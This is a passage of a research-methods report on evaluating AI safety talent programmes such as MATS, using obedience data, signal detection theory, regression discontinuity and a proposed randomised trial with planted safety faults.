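The researchers described the situation to a separate group of 138 students and asked what they would do.

| | Predicted for themselves (138 students) | Did it (149 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 14.1% |
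| Reported the study | 64.5% | 9.4% |

The students who made predictions weren't the ones who faced the choice, but both groups came from the same university, and differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the groups were alike, at most 9.4 of every 64.5 students who said "I would report it" would have been right, or about one in seven. That maximum assumes that every student who would really report the study said so in advance.

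This is a serious problem for surveys that ask AI researchers whether they would escalate a concern. Such a survey would greatly overstate how many warnings a company can expect, though it might still rank people correctly, since those who say yes most firmly could be more likely to act. Reporting was easier in Amsterdam than in most workplaces, because the students could do it anonymously and had no jobs to lose. But they had only a few minutes to decide and nobody to consult, and some of those who obeyed might have complained later, after talking to a friend.

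The team also gave participants a personality questionnaire and found no clear differences among those who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported. Only 14 people reported, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result gives companies no reason to expect that a questionnaire would identify future whistleblowers.

### Better judgment or more alarm

Suppose a company gives its researchers test results to review, some with a hidden fault. After a safety course, they report more of the faults. The course may have taught them to recognize faults, or it may only have made them report anything that looks odd. The company can tell which only if it also counts how often they report faults in results that have none.

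Psychologists separate the two with *signal detection theory*, which engineers first developed for radar. A *hit* is a report of a real fault, and a *false alarm* is a report where there is none. The theory turns each rate into a *z* score, its position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Then

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −½[*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

The first measure, *d′*, is how well someone distinguishes faulty results from sound ones. The second, *c*, is how much evidence she wants before she reports anything. In this invented example, two courses raise the hit rate by the same amount.

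| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| After a course that makes people readier to report | 70% | 22% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| After a course that improves their judgment | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

An evaluator who looked only at hits would rate the two courses equally. But after the first course *d′* is still about 1.3, so people are reporting more without judging any better.

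If 5 of every 100 launches have a real problem, untrained researchers would raise about 12 warnings per 100 launches, and 21% of them would be right. After the first course, they would raise about 24, and 14% would be right. Their managers would notice that six in seven warnings were wrong, and might stop reading them carefully.

The first course would still be worthwhile if a false alarm takes two days to check and a missed problem could do serious harm. For every 100 launches, it leads people to catch one more real problem and raise about 11 more false alarms. A company whose staff are too timid may want to lower *c*, as assertiveness training tries to do, but it shouldn't describe the result as better judgment. Caution, unlike alarm, requires a high *d′* as well as a sensible *c*.

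These measures assume that the evidence for faulty and sound results follows two bell curves of equal width. They also need many cases. If a researcher reviews 20 faulty and 20 sound results and flags 50% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, the 95% confidence interval for her *d′* runs from about 0.4 to 2.2, which is too wide to compare her with a colleague. A researcher can also have a low hit rate because she noticed faults but didn't report them, so the company would need debriefs like those in Alberta to tell whether she missed the faults or stayed silent.

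Measuring judgment also requires someone who knows the right answers. The designer of an exercise knows them because she planted the faults. In real work, if a researcher objects to a release and it goes ahead without visible harm, nobody can be sure whether her objection was a false alarm. A count of the concerns or errors people report at work is even harder to interpret, for the reason Edmondson found in hospitals.

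### When a score decides who gets hired

All these measures would probably work worse once careers depended on them. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they will distort both the number and what it was meant to track. If an AI company promoted researchers for raising concerns, it would soon receive many trivial ones. If it penalized false alarms, researchers would wait until they were certain. With the three odd runs, that could mean waiting until after the launch.

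Raters would behave differently too. The Iranian doctors gave generous scores even though the study's main purpose was feedback. A manager whose rating decides whether a colleague keeps her job has more reason to be generous, or to punish someone who delayed his last release.

Coaching would also matter more in hiring than its small effect on the correlation implies. Suppose half of the applicants pay for coaching that raises their scores by half a standard deviation, and an employer hires the top tenth. About 71% of its hires will have been coached. They may be no less careful than the rest, but the employer will have turned away equally good applicants who didn't know about the coaching or couldn't afford it.

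High-stakes measures may still be useful. In 2024, Britain stopped using a situational judgment test to allocate new doctors' jobs. Sahota and colleagues want policymakers to consider bringing back a test of this kind before students qualify, because scores on the old one were linked to unprofessional behavior. Their case is stronger for using the test to trigger extra help than for using it to exclude people, since most students with low scores never have a recorded lapse.

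An AI company could likewise use exercises to give researchers private feedback and to compare groups, while keeping individual scores from managers. Researchers would then have less reason to rehearse the expected answers. The company could not use the scores to hire or promote, but scores based on a handful of observations per person would often have led it to choose the wrong people anyway.

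## What AI training programmes have shown, and a study that would test them

AI safety training programmes could use such exercises to find out whether their graduates behave differently from similar people they turned away. None appears to have published this comparison. Most of what they report comes from asking graduates how their careers are going.

### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

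In 2026, an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, most of which last less than six months. Funders have put at least $70 million into programmes like these. The specialist, who had no stake in any of the 17, used AI to search for each programme's published results, then checked every figure against the live web page.

| What the auditor looked for | Programmes that had published it, out of 17 |
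|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcomes fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million and says that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months. The auditor found no definition of "impactful" and no indication of how many graduates the figure covers.

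Some programmes may have better evidence that they haven't published. After the audit appeared, ML4Good, which wasn't one of the 17, released an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

A staff member at MATS, a fellowship that matches newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, replied to the audit. The staff member said that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers quickly, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. If human-level AI is only a few years away, the staff member argued, every cohort matters, and admitting weaker fellows for an experiment could do real harm. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and might leave if MATS overruled them. The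 staff member added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had evaluated MATS in detail but never published the results.

These are good reasons not to admit a whole cohort by lottery, but as the auditor pointed out, the programme could still look up what happened to past applicants without changing who gets in or taking up any mentor's time. If the aim is speed, it could compare how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first safety job. A comparison group is also more necessary when the programme chooses the strongest applicants, since they tend to do well wherever they go.

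### Jobs and papers

MATS has published more about its results than most training programmes. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, either in a job or independently, and 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

A 46% response rate implies there were about 157 alumni. The true share doing such work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were.

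The survey also asked what would have happened without the programme. Most respondents (78%) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, but this figure combines two very different answers, and respondents can only guess what they would have done otherwise. It may be more informative that 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, since people that keen might well have entered the field anyway.

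A 2025 survey of MATS alumni drew 123 replies. MATS regards the results as an upper limit on the programme's impact, because successful alumni were more likely to take part. Asked how MATS had helped them, respondents most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21).

AI Safety Camp, which runs short group projects, commissioned an outside assessment from Holton and Yagudin. They received 24 replies to a survey of participants and separately traced the careers of 101 people, 21 of whom had published AI research after the camp but not before. After excluding people with earlier research experience, Holton and Yagudin found 8 who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. They warned that even these 8 might not have needed it, since the camp attracts people already interested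 in AI safety. Yagudin had attended the camp himself, but the assessment is more skeptical than most of what programmes publish about themselves.

All of these evaluations count jobs, papers and funding, and none measures caution, candor or willingness to escalate concerns. A graduate who joined a safety team and published two papers would count as a success even if she had left an awkward result out of both, and one who lost her job for insisting on a recheck might count as a failure.

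Mentors' opinions of the fellows don't fill the gap. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and alignment with the programme's mission, but a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation in these ratings. MATS might therefore learn little from adding a rating for candor, because mentors would probably score the fellows they already admired highly on it.

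### How selection can pass for a training effect

About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and about 120, or roughly one in 18, received offers (MATS, 2026). If applicants' scores had a correlation of 0.3 with their later conduct, as in the earlier arithmetic on selection, the successful applicants would on average behave about 0.6 standard deviations better than the whole applicant pool, even if the programme taught them nothing. Nobody has measured this correlation for MATS, whose scoring rewards research and technical ability, but the same arithmetic applies to the jobs participants get and the papers they publish.

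Using rejected applicants as the comparison group doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* (Jacob, Gacad and colleagues, 2020) compared 55 fellows of an American cancer-research programme with 47 applicants it had turned down. The programme taught researchers how to get proven treatments and policies into use. Afterward, 65.5% of the fellows had published on that subject, compared with 31.9% of the rejected applicants.

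But 36.4% of the fellows had published on the subject before they started, compared with 14.9% of rejected applicants. Adjusting for this and for career stage cut the odds ratio from 3.8 to 2.9. The remaining gap may be partly due to selection, because the faculty also judged each applicant's commitment and potential, which publication records don't fully capture.

### The jump at the cutoff

A *regression discontinuity* design deals with this by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose a programme scores applicants from 0 to 100 and accepts everyone who scores at least 80. Suppose also that the course has no effect, and that each applicant's chance of later reporting a hidden fault, in percent, is half her score. If the accepted applicants average 88 and the rejected ones average 50, then 44% of the first group will report the fault and 25% of the second, so the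 course will seem to have added 19 percentage points. But applicants who scored 79 and 80 will report it at almost the same rate, about 40%. If the course added 10 percentage points, the rate would jump from about 40% to about 50% at the cutoff.

To estimate the jump, an analyst fits a straight line on each side of the cutoff:

*Y* = *a* + *τT* + *b*(*X* − *c*) + *dT*(*X* − *c*) + error

Here *Y* is what an applicant does later, *X* is her score and *c* is the cutoff. *T* is 1 if she scored at or above the cutoff and 0 if she didn't. The slope is *b* below the cutoff and *b* + *d* above it, and *τ* is the jump at the cutoff. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik, 2023) explains that analysts should use only people fairly close to the cutoff, because a line that fits the whole range can be badly wrong at the cutoff, where the jump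 is measured.

The method assumes that without the programme, average conduct would change smoothly with the score at the cutoff. This assumption would fail if staff raised a favorite's score from 79 to 81, or if the cutoff also decided who got a grant. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) adds that some people must have scores near the cutoff. If a panel rates everyone from 1 to 5, there may be nobody just below the cutoff. For such coarse scores, Cattaneo and colleagues describe an alternative that treats people in a narrow band around the cutoff as if they had been randomly assigned to either side, but it requires stronger assumptions.

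Some people decline their offers, and others get in from the waiting list. To allow for this, the analyst divides the jump in conduct by the jump in attendance. If crossing the cutoff raises attendance from 10% to 70% and fault reporting by 6 points, the estimated effect of attending is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points. This estimate applies to borderline applicants whose attendance depended on the cutoff. The calculation assumes that an offer affects conduct only through attendance, and that nobody attends only if rejected.

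The design therefore can't show what a programme does for its best fellows. Someone who has selected participants for ML4Good objected to the audit on these grounds, arguing that the top three participants often have more impact than the other twelve combined. The auditor answered that the top three are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. Either could be right, but a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places mostly needs to know how the programme affects borderline applicants.

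### What the jump would include

*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used this design to study fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Winning a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. The design therefore works for research fellowships, at least when the outcome is a count of papers.

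The jump measures the difference between being accepted and being rejected, and rejection has effects of its own. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a large NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 13 percentage points. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners.

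Comparing fellows with rejected applicants will overstate how much a fellowship's teaching helps create safety researchers if rejection drives people out of AI safety, and understate it if rejection makes them more determined. An evaluator would also have to follow the people who left the field, because the fellows and rejected applicants who stayed would no longer be comparable groups.

Rejected applicants may also get similar training elsewhere. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for the summer 2026 cohort said they had applied before, so some people in a comparison group would probably become fellows later. Either would shrink the measured effect without making the programme less useful to its fellows.

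MATS's selection process also makes the programme harder to evaluate. About 600 applicants reached the last stage on the basis of a combined score, but mentors then made their own rankings. They almost never ranked anyone near the bottom of the 600, so narrowly passing the score's cutoff hardly changed an applicant's chance of a place. An evaluator would instead need to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one that mentor turned down.

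Applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff are likely to be similar. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts, and called fine ranking among the top fifth "largely guesswork". These figures cover only people who were admitted, which makes applications look less informative than they are across all applicants. But admitted people are the right group to look at here, because the cutoff falls among the strong applicants.

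### Why small cohorts must be pooled

A regression discontinuity study needs many more people than a randomised trial, because applicants far from the cutoff contribute little to the estimate. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* puts the required sample at three to four times that of a randomised trial. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, which used data from four published studies, puts it at 9 to 17 times, mainly because analysts drop people whose scores are far from the cutoff.

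A trial of 326 people would therefore need roughly 2,900 to 5,500 applicants. If MATS could use all 600 people from its last stage, it would need between five and ten cohorts. A programme with 12 places and a few hundred applicants would take decades.

Several programmes could pool their data instead. Each would subtract its cutoff from its applicants' scores, so that zero marked the borderline everywhere, and divide by the spread of those scores. The programmes would also need to measure the same outcome, such as performance in the same exercise, and get applicants' permission to use their scores. The pooled result would be an average, which could hide one programme that worked and another that backfired.

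A study that is too small could be worse than none. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, examined 45 political science studies and found that most of those they could reanalyse were too small to detect anything but large effects. About three times as many results fell just above the usual threshold for statistical significance as just below it, which suggests that researchers or journals had dropped many of the results that missed it. Stommes and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their analysis plans in advance where possible, but none of the 17 AI safety programmes had even specified its outcomes beforehand.

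A partial lottery would need fewer people. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) develops designs that favor certain people for places but still make the decision partly at random, with known probabilities. MATS could, for example, accept its 90 strongest applicants as usual and fill the last 30 places by lottery from the next 60. Each cohort would add 30 people to each side of the comparison, so six cohorts would provide 180 per side. Applicants might resent losing a draw, but if the ranking at that point is largely guesswork, chance already largely decides who gets those places.

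### A trial with a hidden fault

Even a perfect comparison of applicants would show only whether a programme as a whole works for people near its cutoff. Researchers could test whether teaching changes caution, candor and escalation by running a randomised trial with a *planted-problem test*, an exercise containing a hidden safety problem, and recording who notices the problem and raises it.

The participants could be staff at several AI companies, or fellows from several programmes. The researchers would randomly assign whole teams rather than individuals, because trained people would pass on what they had learned to untrained teammates. Half of the teams would get the safety training, and the other half would get a technical course of the same length, so that a break from routine or extra attention couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

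Four to six months later, every participant would review two sets of test results as part of her normal work. In one, some of the test questions have leaked into the model's training data, which makes its score meaningless. The other seems to have the same fault, but a reviewer can find out from the training records in fifteen minutes that the company removed the overlapping files before training. The two sets would arrive several weeks apart, in random order.

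The main outcome would be whether the participant reported the real leak, before the deadline, to someone with the authority to stop the work. The researchers would also record whether she opened the training records and whether she raised a false alarm about the harmless set. If she reported the leak, a project lead from another team, who knew about the exercise, would reply that it was probably nothing. The researchers would then record whether she escalated her concern.

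Two raters would score the written record without knowing who had been trained. Even with names removed, trained participants might reveal themselves by using phrases the course had taught them, such as "I'm uncomfortable". To prevent this, someone would have to paraphrase the messages first, or the raters would have to score only facts, such as who received the warning and when.

Counting false alarms makes it possible to tell whether a course improved people's judgment or only made them report more problems. If training raised reports of the real leak from 30% to 45% but false alarms from 10% to 19%, signal-detection scoring would show no improvement in judgment.

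### How many people it would take

According to *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), the required number depends on the size of the effect, how much people vary, the risk of a false positive, and the chance of detecting a real effect. All of the following inputs are assumptions:

- Without training, 30% of people would raise the problem. In the Boston simulation, 25% of anesthesiologists spoke up to a colleague.
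- Training would raise this to 45%.
- The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, with a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test.
- Teams have eight members, and the *intraclass correlation* is 0.05. This is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between teams.

If everyone acted independently, the number of people in each arm of the trial would be

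*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.30, *p*₂ is 0.45 and *p̄* is their average, 0.375. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve, for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. This gives

*n* = (1.342 + 0.568)² ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 163

Members of a team resemble one another, so eight colleagues provide less information than eight strangers. The trial therefore needs more people, by a factor of

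1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35

which brings the number to about 220 in each arm. In whole teams, that is 28 per arm, or 448 people in total.

| Assumption | People per arm |
|---|---|
| As above | 220 |
| Training raises the rate only to 40% | 481 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.12 | 300 |

The two invented companies in the earlier example, where 40% of researchers spoke up at one and 10% at the other, had an intraclass correlation of 0.12. Nobody knows the real figure for AI researchers, so a small pilot should estimate it first. Few companies have 56 suitable teams, so several would have to cooperate. Fellowships would form smaller groups, since MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Smaller groups would reduce the loss from clustering, but the study would need several cohorts.

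### Changing how managers respond

The same trial could test the workplace view. The researchers would randomly choose half of the trained teams and half of the untrained ones. Managers of the chosen teams would have to answer every concern in writing within one working day, say what result would change their mind, and send anything unresolved to the person who approves the release. The other managers would carry on as before.

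| | Managers respond as before | Managers follow the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technical course | 14 teams | 14 teams |
| Safety training | 14 teams | 14 teams |

Comparing the average effects of teaching and management requires no extra people, because the same 56 teams can be divided first into 28 trained and 28 untrained teams, and then by their managers' rule. The managers would need to start applying their rule months before the exercise, because people will believe in it only after seeing what happens to a few real concerns.

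It would take far more people to find out whether teaching works better under the new rule, which statisticians call an *interaction*. The trial would have to estimate the effect of training twice, once under each kind of manager, and subtract one from the other. Each estimate would use only half of the people, and the errors in both would add up. If *N* is the total number of people and *σ*² is the variance between them, then

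variance of the average training effect = 4*σ*² ÷ *N*

variance of the interaction = 16*σ*² ÷ *N*

The margin of error is therefore twice as wide, and halving it takes four times as many people. The trial would need about 1,800 people to detect an interaction of 15 points, for example if training added 7.5 points under ordinary managers and 22.5 under the new rule. Detecting an interaction half that size would take more than 7,000 people, which may be more than the field could supply.

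### Consent, suspicion and later follow-up

The exercise works only if participants don't know which results contain the fault, but they can agree to this beforehand. The researchers would tell them that some assignments over the next two years would be exercises, without saying which, and would explain each one afterwards. Participants could then withdraw their data. Managers would also have to consent, because the trial tests their behavior too. They would never see individual scores.

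People who know about the exercises might dismiss a real fault as a planted one. The company would therefore need a rule that staff treat every fault as real, and an independent person on call to confirm whether a fault was planted after someone reports it. No real release should depend on the planted results. If a participant tried to halt a launch or call a regulator because of them, the person on call would step in and tell her they were planted.

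Some participants will still guess that it is an exercise, and trained ones may guess more often because their course has taught them to expect hidden problems. The experimenters should ask everyone afterwards, before revealing the answer, whether they suspected an exercise. They should keep those who did in the main analysis, because dropping them would remove more people from the trained group, perhaps the most alert ones, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Using several versions of the fault would make it harder for colleagues to warn one another. Many researchers now have AI agents review results for them, so the experimenters should also record whether the participant or her agent found the leak, and what she did once she knew.

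After two years, everyone would do a new exercise, including those who had changed jobs. If a quarter had dropped out by then, the chance of detecting a 15-point difference would fall from 80% to about 70%. Starting with 34 teams per group instead of 28 would make up for this, but only if people in both groups dropped out for similar reasons.

The researchers would also have to check whether behaviour in the exercise matches behaviour in real work. Incident records alone would not be enough because, as in Edmondson's hospital units, a rise in reported errors may only mean that people are more open. An independent reviewer could recheck a random sample of each participant's finished safety tests for faults the participant had missed and software changes they hadn't disclosed. If people who reported the planted leak did no better in this check, the trial would have measured little more than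 how people behave in exercises.

### Results that would count against each view

The table shows what share of people would raise the planted problem if each view were the whole explanation. The numbers are invented, with the same 15-point effect as before.

| | Neither change | Training only | New rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 30% | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Selected | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
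| Produced by the workplace | 30% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Training works only with the new rule | 30% | 30% | 30% | 45% |

The results would count against the teaching view if trained people raised the leak no more often than untrained ones, or if an early gain had vanished after two years even where managers welcomed concerns. A gain with enough extra false alarms would also count against it. But if a trial of this size found no difference, its 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 percentage points either way. It could rule out the 15-point gain but not a gain of 5 points, and it would not test a longer or better course.

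A large and lasting effect of either change would count against the selection view, because random assignment would have made the groups similar in character at the start. The researchers should also give everyone a similar exercise before assigning the teams. If the people who raised the problem in that exercise were no more likely than others to raise a new one two years later, it would be hard to argue that employers should hire for this quality. A single exercise measures a person very imprecisely, so using several at each stage would make the test much fairer.

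The workplace view predicts that the new rule will change what people do. The view would be less plausible if managers followed the rule and their teams still kept quiet, or if trained people raised problems just as often after moving to employers that ignored their concerns. But if managers sent polite replies and changed nothing else, their teams' silence would show only that this rule was too weak, so evaluators would have to check whether any concern had ever delayed a release.

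The effect in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect. If training works only when managers respond, each change looks useless on its own, and its effect averages 7.5 points across the trial. With 448 people, the trial would have only about a 30% chance of detecting either average effect, and about the same chance of showing that the two changes depend on each other. A company might then abandon both, although together they would have raised the share of people who spoke up by half.
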